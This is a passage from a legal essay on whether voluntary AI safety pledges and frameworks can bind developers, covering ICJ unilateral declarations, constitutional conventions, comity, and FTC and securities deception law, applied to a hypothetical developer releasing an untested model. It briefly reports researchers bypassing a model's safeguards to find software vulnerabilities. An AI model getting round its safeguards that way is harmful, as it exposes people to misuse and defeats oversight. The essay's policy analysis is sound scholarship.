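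The Constitutional Court gave the section some force in 2001. The National Gambling Board wanted to stop the province of KwaZulu-Natal from introducing its own electronic system for monitoring gambling machines. The court refused the board's application, in large part because the two sides had made no proper effort to settle. It expected each public body to fundamentally reconsider its position before litigating, not just exchange lawyers' letters.

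Section 41 therefore specifies who owes the duty, much of what it requires and a consequence for breaking it. Someone who accepts the inherence claim would add that the drafters only recorded what would have been true anyway. That may be so, but they evidently preferred to state it explicitly.

In the test case, sending the parties back to talk would do little good. Before the model is released, it helps only if the developer holds the release in the meantime. After release, they would be discussing a test that should already have happened. The section also covers only organs of state. A private company can count as one when it exercises a public power or performs a public function under legislation, but training a powerful model is not enough to qualify.

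### A promise to the world at large

International law has a rule that looks much closer to a company's public pledge. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but while the cases were pending, French officials announced that the atmospheric tests would end. The president's office issued a communiqué in June 1974, and President Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference in July that the current round would be the last. His foreign minister repeated the message at the United Nations, and his defence minister did so to the press.

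In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the court held that these statements bound France. A state's public statement creates a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if no other state gives anything in return, accepts the promise or replies to it. The court based the binding force on good faith, and compared it to the rule that states must keep their treaties. It also said that courts should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. The rule on declarations doesn't contradict the accessory view, because the obligation comes from the declaration.

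The court inferred France's intention to be bound from what its officials had said and the circumstances in which they said it, although France had never stated that it was accepting a legal obligation. Judge de Castro, who dissented, saw no sign that France had wanted to create an obligation with the force of a treaty. His objection matters for voluntary pledges because a court that infers intention this readily could turn many policy statements into legal obligations.

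The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, set out the conditions in ten Guiding Principles in 2006:

- The state must make the declaration publicly and show a will to be bound.
- Someone with authority to bind the state must make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always have that authority.
- It creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and any doubt favours a narrow reading.
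- To judge its effect, a court looks at the content, the circumstances and the reactions of others.

A state may make a declaration orally or in writing, and may address it to the whole international community or to entities other than states. Whether the state can later revoke it is a separate question.

If the developer in the test case were a state, it would probably be bound. It published the promise in a document that its leadership presumably approved, and the promise is at least as specific as France's announcements were. The developer's intention to be bound is more doubtful, since companies call these documents policies and usually expect to revise them. But France was also describing its plans, and the court still held it to them.

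The White House accord would do worse under the same conditions. It uses "should" and does not define its controls, so very little of it would be binding if read narrowly.

In *Nuclear Tests*, the court found that France was bound but did not order it to do anything. It dismissed the cases because it concluded that Australia and New Zealand had already obtained what they wanted. New Zealand tried to revive its case in 1995, when France announced new underground tests, but the court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere. A developer that promised to test "models above threshold X" could expect a court to read the promise just as literally if it released an untested model just below the threshold.

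### Declarations that did not bind

Later cases have kept the rule narrow. *Frontier Dispute* (1986) concerned the border between Burkina Faso and Mali. In 1975 Mali's president had told a news agency that his government would comply with the decision of an African mediation commission, even if it found that the border ran through Bamako, the capital. At first reading, Burkina Faso's case for holding Mali to this statement seems strong, because the statement was public, emphatic and made by a head of state.

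The judges nonetheless gave the interview no legal effect. They explained that France had been in an unusual position in 1974. It could not negotiate an agreement with Australia or New Zealand without weakening its claim that its tests were lawful, so a unilateral declaration was the practical way to bind itself. Mali and its neighbour, by contrast, could have made an ordinary reciprocal agreement to accept the commission's findings. Since they had not, the judges saw no reason to treat an interview as a substitute.

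This reasoning creates a difficulty for a claimant in the test case. A developer that wants to bind itself can sign a contract with an evaluator or a government body. This option was available in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 about access to their models. A developer that publishes a policy instead has arguably shown that it did not want the legal consequences of a contract.

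The claimant can fairly reply that a developer cannot sign a contract with every person a dangerous model might harm, and that its promise is addressed to all of them. In that respect the developer resembles France, which spoke to the whole world, more than Mali, which was dealing with one neighbour. This reply weakens the inference but does not remove it, because the developer could still have made the promise to a public agency acting on everyone's behalf.

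In *Bolivia v Chile* (2018), Bolivia used a broader set of arguments to ask the court to declare that Chile had a duty to negotiate giving it sovereign access to the Pacific. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and Chilean presidents and ministers had repeatedly said they were willing to discuss such access. The judges held that these statements showed Chile was willing to negotiate but did not show that it had undertaken a legal obligation to do so.

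Bolivia also relied on estoppel, which can stop a state from going back on a representation. The court rejected the argument because Bolivia had not shown that it changed its position, to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage, in reliance on what Chile said. The court also rejected Bolivia's argument from legitimate expectations because it found no general rule of international law that turns an expectation into an obligation. Tribunals do protect the expectations of foreign investors, but they do so under investment treaties that promise fair treatment. Finally, Bolivia argued that decades of statements and exchanges had a cumulative effect even if no single one was binding. The court answered that arguments that fail individually do not create an obligation together.

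Under this reasoning, a developer that joined the 2023 commitments, signed in Seoul, published a framework and then signed the accord is not bound by the series if none of the documents binds it individually. Showing that the public expected an outside test would not be enough either. The history might still help to show what the developer meant by its clearest promise. The framework's phrase "will not release" is firmer than Chile's expressions of willingness, so *Bolivia v Chile* weakens a claim based on the accord more than one based on the framework.

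### What an analogy to a company would need

One objection is that these duties all fall on states and public bodies. Federal loyalty binds the German federation and its states, Article 4(3) binds the Union and its members, section 41 binds organs of state, and the rule in *Nuclear Tests* binds countries. None of them applies to a private developer as it stands, so a claimant needs a reason to extend them.

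The best available reason is that a few developers now make decisions with public consequences. Halberstam describes German and European courts as treating public power as a public trust, which each government must exercise with regard for the whole political system. Someone could argue that the power to release a dangerous model deserves the same treatment, although governments hold their powers under a constitution that exists for the public's benefit, while a company gets its models by investing its own and its shareholders' money. The argument may persuade a legislature to impose duties on developers, but it doesn't show that courts have already done so.

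American law offers especially little support for this view. Halberstam finds that American courts usually treat the powers of government as "entitlements", which Congress or a state may use for its own political reasons without considering the system as a whole. There are exceptions, such as the rule against state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce, and he would like judges to build on them. Since American courts seldom require loyalty even between governments, they are unlikely to require it from an AI developer.

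Another objection is that the White House accord lacks a source for such duties, even if companies could owe them. Loyalty and sincere cooperation operate inside a constitution or treaty that created a lasting association, gave it institutions and, in these examples, gave a court jurisdiction over its disputes. The accord sets up no institution or court, and a signatory can withdraw without leaving a legal community. Calling the signatories' regular meetings a cooperative enterprise would not supply these features.

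Unilateral declarations largely avoid this second objection, since a state can bind itself without a treaty. But they depend on a rule of international law that gives them legal force. That rule is easier to justify between states, which have no common legislature and often no practical way to contract with everyone affected. A developer is subject to legislatures and ordinary contract law, so the claimant would have to find a rule in the relevant national law that makes a private promise binding without acceptance or payment.

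Some national laws do contain such a rule. Scots law enforces a unilateral promise if the person who makes it intends to be legally bound. The German Civil Code requires someone who publicly offers a reward to pay whoever performs the act, even if that person did not act for the sake of the reward, although German law otherwise generally requires a contract. English law usually requires either something in return or a formal deed. American law also generally requires an exchange, but it makes an exception for certain promises that people have relied on. So the developer's promise might bind it by itself under Scots law, but probably not under English or American law. Even under Scots law, the claimant would have to prove that the developer intended to be legally bound.

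For the analogy to hold, someone must also be entitled to enforce the company's promise. When a state makes a promise to the world, other states can demand that it keep it. If a company makes one to the public, a court would have to either let anyone sue or find some person or body with a better claim than others. Governments could avoid that problem by making the promise themselves. If a government publicly declared to other countries that it would allow no model above threshold X to leave its territory without an outside test, and meant to be bound, those countries could hold it to the declaration. The government would then need domestic law to control the developer.

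A developer that wanted to be bound could remove much of the doubt by stating in its framework that it intends the testing promise to be legally binding and naming a body that may enforce it. If the framework lacks such a statement, a court applying the reasoning in *Frontier Dispute* could reasonably count that against the claimant.

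## Comity and political convention: obligations that courts leave to politics

A developer that never meant to bind itself legally may still have an obligation that people take seriously. Such obligations are common in public life. No British monarch since 1708 has refused assent to a bill that both houses of Parliament passed, yet no court would order a monarch to give it. Someone who sees the White House accord as this kind of obligation can accept that nobody can sue over it and still think it binds developers politically.

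### Comity

Comity is the respect that courts, states or branches of government give each other's acts even though no rule strictly obliges them to. The classic American statement of it comes from *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895). The liquidator of a French firm had won a judgment in France against two New York merchants and sued in the United States to collect, but the merchants wanted to reopen the whole dispute. The Supreme Court placed comity between "absolute obligation" and "mere courtesy and good will", and described it as the recognition one nation gives another's official acts, with due regard for the rights of its own citizens.

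The Court refused, by five votes to four, to treat the French judgment as conclusive. It would normally have honoured the result of a fair foreign trial, but French courts re-examined American judgments on the merits, so it treated French judgments the same way. On the same day it accepted a Canadian judgment as conclusive because Canadian courts respected American ones. The dissenters thought retaliation was a job for the government, not judges.

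So comity can decide who wins a lawsuit, but the authority that extends it keeps some freedom to refuse. The extent of that freedom depends on who owes comity to whom. *Hilton* concerned comity between states, with a court acting for one of them. Comity between courts often means that one court waits for another. In *Younger v. Harris* (1971), the Supreme Court relied on comity in telling federal judges not to interrupt state criminal prosecutions except in unusual circumstances. Between branches of government, comity is mostly self-restraint. The House of Commons, for example, has resolved that its members should not discuss cases before the courts. The Speaker can waive that rule, and no judge can punish a member who ignores it.

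These relationships are all between public authorities. A company's safety policy is not an official act that a court or a foreign government could recognise, so comity has little bearing on the developer in the test case. Comity would matter if an American agency accepted the results of a British government test instead of running its own. *Hilton* is useful mainly for its condition of reciprocity. A developer that waits for outside tests only if its rivals do too is applying a similar condition, and may stop waiting once one rival does.

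### The Canadian convention of 1981

The accord's signatories might be creating something closer to a constitutional convention, a rule of political practice that officials treat as obligatory but courts do not enforce.

Until 1982, only the British Parliament could amend the central parts of Canada's constitution. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau planned to ask it for a final package of changes, including a charter of rights and a procedure for making later amendments in Canada. Eight of the ten provinces objected. Three of them asked their courts of appeal whether he needed the provinces' consent, and the question reached the Supreme Court of Canada as the *Patriation Reference*.

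In September 1981, seven of the nine judges found no law that required provincial consent. But six of the nine found a convention that required "a substantial degree" of it. They used three questions from the British constitutional scholar Ivor Jennings:

- What are the precedents?
- Did the people who set them believe that a rule bound them?
- Is there a reason for the rule?

Earlier amendments that changed provincial powers had gone ahead only with the provinces' agreement. Federal politicians had acknowledged this practice as a rule, and the reason for the rule was Canada's federal character.

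The provinces also argued that a convention can become law if people observe it for long enough. The seven judges rejected this and noted that nobody had shown them an example. The six who found that the convention existed agreed that courts could not enforce it, because political institutions had made the rule and conventions can contradict the legal rules that judges must apply. That is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes that years of voluntary testing will become a legal duty on their own.

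The ruling nevertheless led Trudeau to resume negotiations, although he had the legal power to proceed alone. In November he reached an agreement with nine provinces, but Quebec refused. Quebec then claimed that convention gave it a veto. The court rejected the claim in 1982 because Quebec had not shown that the other governments accepted such a rule, and public expectation of Quebec's consent would not have been enough to establish one.

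A finding of this kind would have some value in the test case, because customers, investors and legislators could draw their own conclusions from a court's declaration that the developer had broken a rule of its trade. Canadian courts could answer the question in 1981 because statutes allow governments to refer questions to them. American federal courts, however, decide only actual disputes between parties and do not give advisory opinions, so a claimant there could not ask a court merely to declare that a convention exists.

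### A convention written into statute

Under the Sewel convention, the UK Parliament will not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature concerned, such as the Scottish Parliament. In 2016 Parliament added a sentence to the Scotland Act that "recognised" this convention, so it was already in statute when the UK Supreme Court considered it.

In *Miller* (2017), the court held by eight to three that ministers needed an Act of Parliament to start Britain's withdrawal from the European Union. The Scottish government's chief law officer argued that such an Act called for the Scottish Parliament's consent. The judges unanimously held that the convention on seeking this consent was not a matter for them, even in its statutory form, writing that judges are "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions". They took the statute's phrases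 "it is recognised" and "will not normally" as signs that Parliament had acknowledged the convention without turning it into a legal rule.

The accord suggests that legislators might one day codify its steps, but *Miller* shows that this might not make them binding. If Congress passed a statute recognising that developers "should" have robust internal controls, a court could read it as the British judges read the Scotland Act, as acknowledging a political convention without creating a legal duty. To create a duty, the statute would need mandatory wording and someone entitled to enforce it.

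The Sewel convention also shows that a convention can fail to restrain a government when breaching it has few consequences. In 2018 the Scottish Parliament refused consent to the main bill on withdrawal from the EU. In January 2020 the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all refused consent to the bill carrying out the withdrawal agreement. Westminster passed both bills. Ministers relied on the word "normally" in the convention, arguing that the circumstances were not normal.

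### Cooperation as a fact and as a limit

Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach to cooperation in *Quebec v. Canada* (2015). For years, federal and provincial officials had jointly run a firearms register. In 2012 the federal Parliament stopped requiring owners to register rifles and shotguns, and ordered officials to destroy the existing records. Quebec wanted the records of its residents to set up a provincial register. It argued that the principle of cooperative federalism prevented Parliament from dismantling a joint scheme in this way.

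Five of the nine judges ruled against Quebec. They accepted that Canadian governments often cooperate and that this practice can help courts interpret the division of powers. But they held that cooperation can't limit a power that the constitution gives to one government or oblige that government to help the other. The four dissenters would have required the federal government to show some regard for Quebec's interests when dismantling the partnership.

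The majority's reasoning suggests that years of cooperation do not by themselves take away a participant's freedom to leave. In the test case, a developer that has shared test results with rivals and government evaluators can stop, and a court that followed this case would find nothing wrong unless a contract or statute required the developer to continue. The dissent is more persuasive where one side has built something in reliance on the scheme, but that argument rests on the reliance rather than on the cooperation itself.

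### German loyalty between constitutional organs

German lawyers treat some of the same matters as law. *Verfassungsorgantreue* (loyalty between constitutional organs) requires bodies such as the president, the government, parliament and the Constitutional Court to show regard for each other and work together loyally. Unlike federal loyalty, it applies within one level of government.

Schenke (1977), in *Die Verfassungsorgantreue*, took up the idea a year after the federal president urged it on the country's institutions in a speech. He distinguishes the legal principle from good political style. On his account, the principle guides how lawyers read the constitution, forbids organs to abuse their powers, and creates unwritten duties. For example, the government may have to help members of parliament draft their bills, and other organs should not frustrate a case pending before the Constitutional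 Court. A law that parliament passes in breach of the principle is generally void.

When Schenke wrote, the Constitutional Court had left open whether the principle existed and had declined to apply it in the case before it. Later judgments refer to the principle. Even Schenke doesn't think judges can enforce all of it, since in his view a court may check organs only by a narrower standard than the one they must follow. He also holds that the principle works only together with the constitution's rules on who has which powers.

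In Britain, convention governs how Westminster treats the Scottish Parliament, while in Germany a court decides comparable questions of institutional respect. Whether a norm is law therefore depends heavily on whether the country's courts are willing to rule on it, and not only on its content. The German example is still little help to someone suing a developer, because the principle of institutional respect, like that of federal loyalty, binds only public bodies.

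### What "morally binding" claims

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Outlook India explains the first phrase as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. That is closer to a political obligation than a moral one, since a moral promise binds even if nobody is watching. The comparison with a constitution is useful, though probably not in the way Trump intended, because constitutions contain rules that no court enforces. Those rules depend on office-holders expecting to lose something if they break them.

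Trump's main argument for letting the companies "self-police", as he put it, is that regulation would stifle an industry in which the United States leads. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his adviser David Sacks made sure that an earlier executive order was voluntary to avoid "regulatory capture" by the biggest labs, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford lawyers and licence applications more easily than small ones, so a licensing system might protect them from competition.

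This objection to licensing is reasonable, but it applies to the accord too. Under the accord, the largest developers are to write the standards by which outsiders will judge them. Anyone who fears that these companies would capture a government agency should also worry about rules they draft among themselves.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Sacks also argued that "security laws" would punish companies for neglecting safety problems. He might mean securities laws, which protect investors, or laws on computer security. Either way, his defense of self-policing relies on the law. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders.

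BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), written in June about the executive order, argues that review lets government and industry exchange information, while accountability usually requires standards, independent evaluation, and a way to check conduct against a company's promises. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, so it has good reason to favor self-regulation. The distinction also applies to the accord, which by that measure is a plan for self-regulation that still lacks most of these elements.

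Some of the pressure for firmer rules comes from Anthropic, which signed the accord. In June, three months before signing, it wrote that rules for the industry "should be codified in strong regulation" and should apply equally to all frontier developers. Its signature therefore doesn't show that it considered a voluntary pledge sufficient.

### The pressure behind a voluntary scheme

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives federal agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted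 partners, whom the developer and the government can select together.

On its face, the order obliges no developer to do anything. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government "or any other person", so nobody could sue a developer for refusing access. Yet Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* predicted that taking part might prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a developer that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds.

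The order's wording does not rule that out. Section 3(c) says only that the section itself does not authorise licensing, and section 5(a) preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), said the company "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs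 a licence, and notes that the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress, relying on public accounts, traced Lutnick's letter to section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. Just Security pointed out soon afterwards that the government had not published its order.

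Anthropic confirms the main facts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It explains that the controls took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Why the department acted is less clear. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the letter followed when Anthropic declined. Anthropic traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Both accounts could be true, since the report may have prompted the request. If the official is right, Anthropic declined a voluntary request and faced a legal prohibition within days. But the evidence for that link is one anonymous source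 with an interest in making the company look uncooperative.

The company's response shows how much leverage the government had. On 12 June Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) justified recalling a model. By 26 June the Commerce Department was allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter that day, the department wrote that Anthropic "has committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards". On 30 June Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to support the tests. Some of this continued work it had been doing for nearly two years. Sobhan (2026),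 in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

These events show that a government can make a nominally voluntary scheme hard to refuse, but they are much weaker evidence that such pressure makes companies keep their pledges. The agencies had until about 1 August to design the access framework, so Anthropic could hardly have broken it in June, and neither side claimed that Anthropic had broken a published promise. The company already had an arrangement with the Commerce Department for testing models before release. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place or was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). Penalties for known breaches give companies a reason to keep their pledges, whereas a sudden licence requirement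 gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which may or may not make their models safer.

### Could AI pledges become conventions?

Jennings's questions give a fair test. For the promise in the test case, the precedents would be occasions when developers held a model back until an outsider had tested it. Any such record is short, since the first White House commitments date from 2023, while the Canadian judges looked at amendments going back decades. A long history is not strictly necessary, though, and Jennings thought that one precedent with a good reason could be enough. This rule has such a reason, because a developer has a strong financial interest in finding its own model safe.

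It is harder to tell whether developers believe that a rule binds them. A company may allow outside tests because its engineers find them useful, or because it fears another letter from the Commerce Department. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction when he wrote that a person who hands money to a gunman was obliged to do so but had no obligation to. Anthropic's promises of 30 June are hard to classify in these terms, since it made some of them while its models were under restriction but had already worked with government testers for years. The accord offers slightly more evidence of a shared rule, because its signatories called the controls critical whether or not the law requires them, although they used "should" when setting out the controls themselves.

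Conventions also need a stable group of people who expect to deal with each other again. Canada's prime minister had to face the same premiers the following year, whatever happened to the constitution. The accord has only six signatories. A new developer, or a foreign one that releases its model's weights for anyone to download, may feel no obligation to follow a practice it never joined. Each time such a developer gains customers by skipping the tests, the signatories have less reason to wait for their own tests.

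The public seems ready to impose a political penalty for a breach. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Outlook India, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies were doing too little to guard against serious harm. Voters can't remove a chief executive, but they can press politicians, who can pass laws or threaten to. Customers, investors and employees can press the company directly. All of them have to know about the breach first. Everyone in Canada could see whether the provinces had agreed, but in the test case the public would have to learn both that the model was above threshold X and that no outsider had tested it. The developer controls most of that information.

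By these criteria, outside testing before release is at most an emerging convention. Better evidence of a convention would be a case in which a developer delayed a profitable model because the outside test was late and gave its promise as the reason, and other developers criticised a competitor that had not waited.

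## The view that breaking a public pledge is already unlawful deception

When seven companies made their commitments at the White House in July 2023, advocacy groups and some members of Congress welcomed them but asked for enforceable rules. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye replied that the FTC could already enforce the commitments because it can act against companies that mislead consumers. A company that publicly promises outside testing and then skips it has arguably misled them. This argument requires only a public statement that doesn't match the facts, and doesn't depend on a theory of good faith or solemn declarations.

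This view does rely on a statute, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The section does not mention AI or require anyone to make a safe model, but its ban on deception creates a duty not to mislead. A farmer may be free to keep hens indoors, but not to sell their eggs as free-range. Likewise, a developer can comply by keeping its promise about testing, never making one, or telling customers plainly that no outsider has tested the new model.

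### What the agency has to show

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived.

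A representation can be express or implied, and it can appear almost anywhere. Kelley Drye mentions privacy policies, terms of service, blog posts and public forums. The agency looks at the "net impression", which is what the whole statement conveys to an ordinary reader, "not to a contracts lawyer", as the firm puts it. A bold promise at the top of a document may therefore still be deceptive despite qualifications deep in the text.

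Anthropic's safety framework could give the impression of a firmer commitment than its text made. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the version of February 2026, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But it acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critic similarly allowed that a sentence about pausing training "might be technically true" but thought that people had read more into it.

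Both comments come from people who follow AI safety closely, so they don't show that consumers in general were misled. Under the 1983 statement, the agency should consider the audience a company is addressing. A hospital's purchasing department, for example, may read the revision clause that a casual chatbot user would miss.

The agency also does not pursue puffery, because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. "We care deeply about safety" is puffery in most settings, while "An outside evaluator tested this model before release" is a factual claim because it is either true or false.

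The agency presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, but a company can offer evidence that customers did not care. Kelley Drye does not discuss materiality, although it may be the hardest element to prove for AI pledges.

### Google Buzz and the Safe Harbor

The FTC has enforced promises to follow voluntary schemes before. The best-known example involves Google, which has since signed both the 2023 commitments and the White House accord.

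In February 2010 Google launched a social network, Google Buzz, inside Gmail. Google had told users in its privacy policy that it would ask for their consent before using their information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. According to the FTC's complaint, Google used Gmail users' information to build the network without asking, and some users who declined to join were still enrolled in parts of it. By default, the service could also reveal the people a user emailed most.

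Another count in the complaint is closer to the AI pledges. Google had publicly declared that it followed the US-EU Safe Harbor, a scheme that let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they certified that they respected a set of privacy principles. No law required Google to join. But the FTC alleged that Google's claim to follow the principles was false because it had not given people notice and a choice about new uses of their data, as the principles required.

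Google settled in 2011 without admitting the allegations. The settlement order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to run a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code of conduct.

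A deception case can thus end by imposing much the same duty that the company had avoided. The order required Google to hire an outside assessor, which Section 5 itself did not. If the developer in the test case settled on similar terms, it might have to accept outside testing for years. But the final order came twenty months after the launch of Buzz, and an AI model can do a lot of harm in that time. The FTC can, however, ask a court for an injunction while a case is pending.

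The precedent has two weaknesses. First, Google settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's theory, and Kelley Drye admits that most of the agency's privacy cases have also ended in settlements. Second, the Safe Harbor claim was easy to check. Many later cases concerned companies that had let their certification lapse while still advertising it, and in 2014 the FTC settled with twelve of them. The accord has no certification that could lapse, and its principles are less precise than Safe Harbor's privacy principles.

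Google may face more legal risk than the other signatories. The 2011 order, which runs until 2031, also prohibits it from misrepresenting how far it complies with privacy, security or other compliance programmes sponsored by a government or anyone else. It is doubtful that a one-page accord counts as a "compliance program". If it does, a false claim by Google to follow it would violate an existing order, and the government could seek civil penalties immediately, which the FTC usually cannot do for a first deception under Section 5.

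### The European rule on codes of conduct

European Union law expressly covers broken voluntary codes. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers by failing to honour a code of conduct it has undertaken to follow. The commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm" and verifiable, and the trader must have indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it. As in the United States, the breach must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy.

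The legal text of the article distinguishes a promise from puffery, whereas American lawyers have to find that distinction in agency policy and case law. The accord counts as puffery under the article because "should implement" is aspirational and nobody can verify compliance with undefined controls.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 offer a stronger basis for a deception claim. Their promise not to deploy a model that exceeds a company's own risk thresholds is firm, and it becomes verifiable once the company publishes a precise threshold. But the signatories called the commitments voluntary, and a consumer authority would need evidence that a company told customers it was bound by them.

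A company's own framework may not count as a code, since the directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules for traders who undertake to be bound by it, which suggests rules shared by several companies. This may matter little, because Article 6(1) separately prohibits misleading consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments", and a false promise in a company's own policy fits those words well. National authorities enforce these rules, and since 2022 member states have had to give consumers harmed by a breach access to remedies such as compensation. The directive protects consumers in their dealings with traders, so a person injured by someone else's use of the model would usually need another legal basis for a claim.

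### Promises to investors

Investors have stronger private remedies than consumers do, and often more money at stake. Under American securities law, a company can be liable for a false or misleading statement that is material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For most statements, investors must also show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

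This view is hard to apply to safety pledges because courts often treat ethical language as puffery. The leading example is a 2017 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Hewlett-Packard had rewritten its code of business conduct after a spying scandal, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the new code. In 2010 Hurd resigned after the board found that he had violated it by submitting inaccurate expense reports and concealing his relationship with a contractor. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued on behalf of investors.

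The judges ruled for the company. They regarded a code of ethics as "inherently aspirational", a statement of how people ought to behave that does not imply they always do. If every breach of a code made its publication fraudulent, companies would be unwise to publish one. The judges also noted that securities regulators already expected companies to disclose their codes, so investors learned little from seeing one published.

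A developer would cite this decision, and would be right to do so for much of a typical framework. A sentence such as "we aim to develop AI responsibly" is no firmer than Hewlett-Packard's code. The promise in the test case differs because it describes a step in releasing a product, and the developer's leaders decide whether to take that step. Hewlett-Packard had not told investors that an outsider would check Hurd's expense reports before the company paid them.

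Courts have been less forgiving about concrete safety claims. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety came first and that its accident rates were improving. In 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A federal judge declined to dismiss the company's statements as puffery and let the investors' suit proceed, and the case settled for $265 million. The settlement compensated investors for the fall in their shares' value, so even a successful claim of this kind does nothing directly for the people who were hurt.

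### Anthropic's filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement for investors that American law requires before a public sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as keeping one safety pledge but making another conditional. Anthropic will still accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its models. It will not slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks a slowdown has to happen across the industry.

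Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing also describes existing safeguards, including strict guardrails and trusted access programmes meant to block misuse. Statements like these support a lawsuit better than a mission statement does, because an investor can compare them with what the company was doing on the day of the filing.

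Most of the safety discussion, however, consists of warnings. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world realise AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One of these risks is that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The company also warned of lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

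These warnings protect Anthropic because an investor who has read that safeguards may fall behind will find it hard to claim that the company guaranteed otherwise. But the Ninth Circuit held in a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already materialised. Anthropic's filing reduces that danger by mentioning its recent security incidents. A warning in a prospectus is also of little use against a consumer who saw only the safety policy.

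Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was firmer in public. On the day trading began, he said that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This may be consistent with the filing, since a company can delay its own unsafe models without slowing the whole field. But an investor who heard only Amodei could easily infer a broader promise than the filing contains.

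Liability also depends on where a company makes a statement. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, the company is liable to buyers of the shares even if it made an honest mistake. The usual statutory protection for forecasts and plans does not cover initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore have good reason to move firm safety promises out of the filing or attach conditions to them. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that this is roughly what happened to the pledge on pacing, though Anthropic may simply believe that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

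### The test case under "we will"

The developer's sentence beginning "we will not release" was still on its website when it released the untested model.

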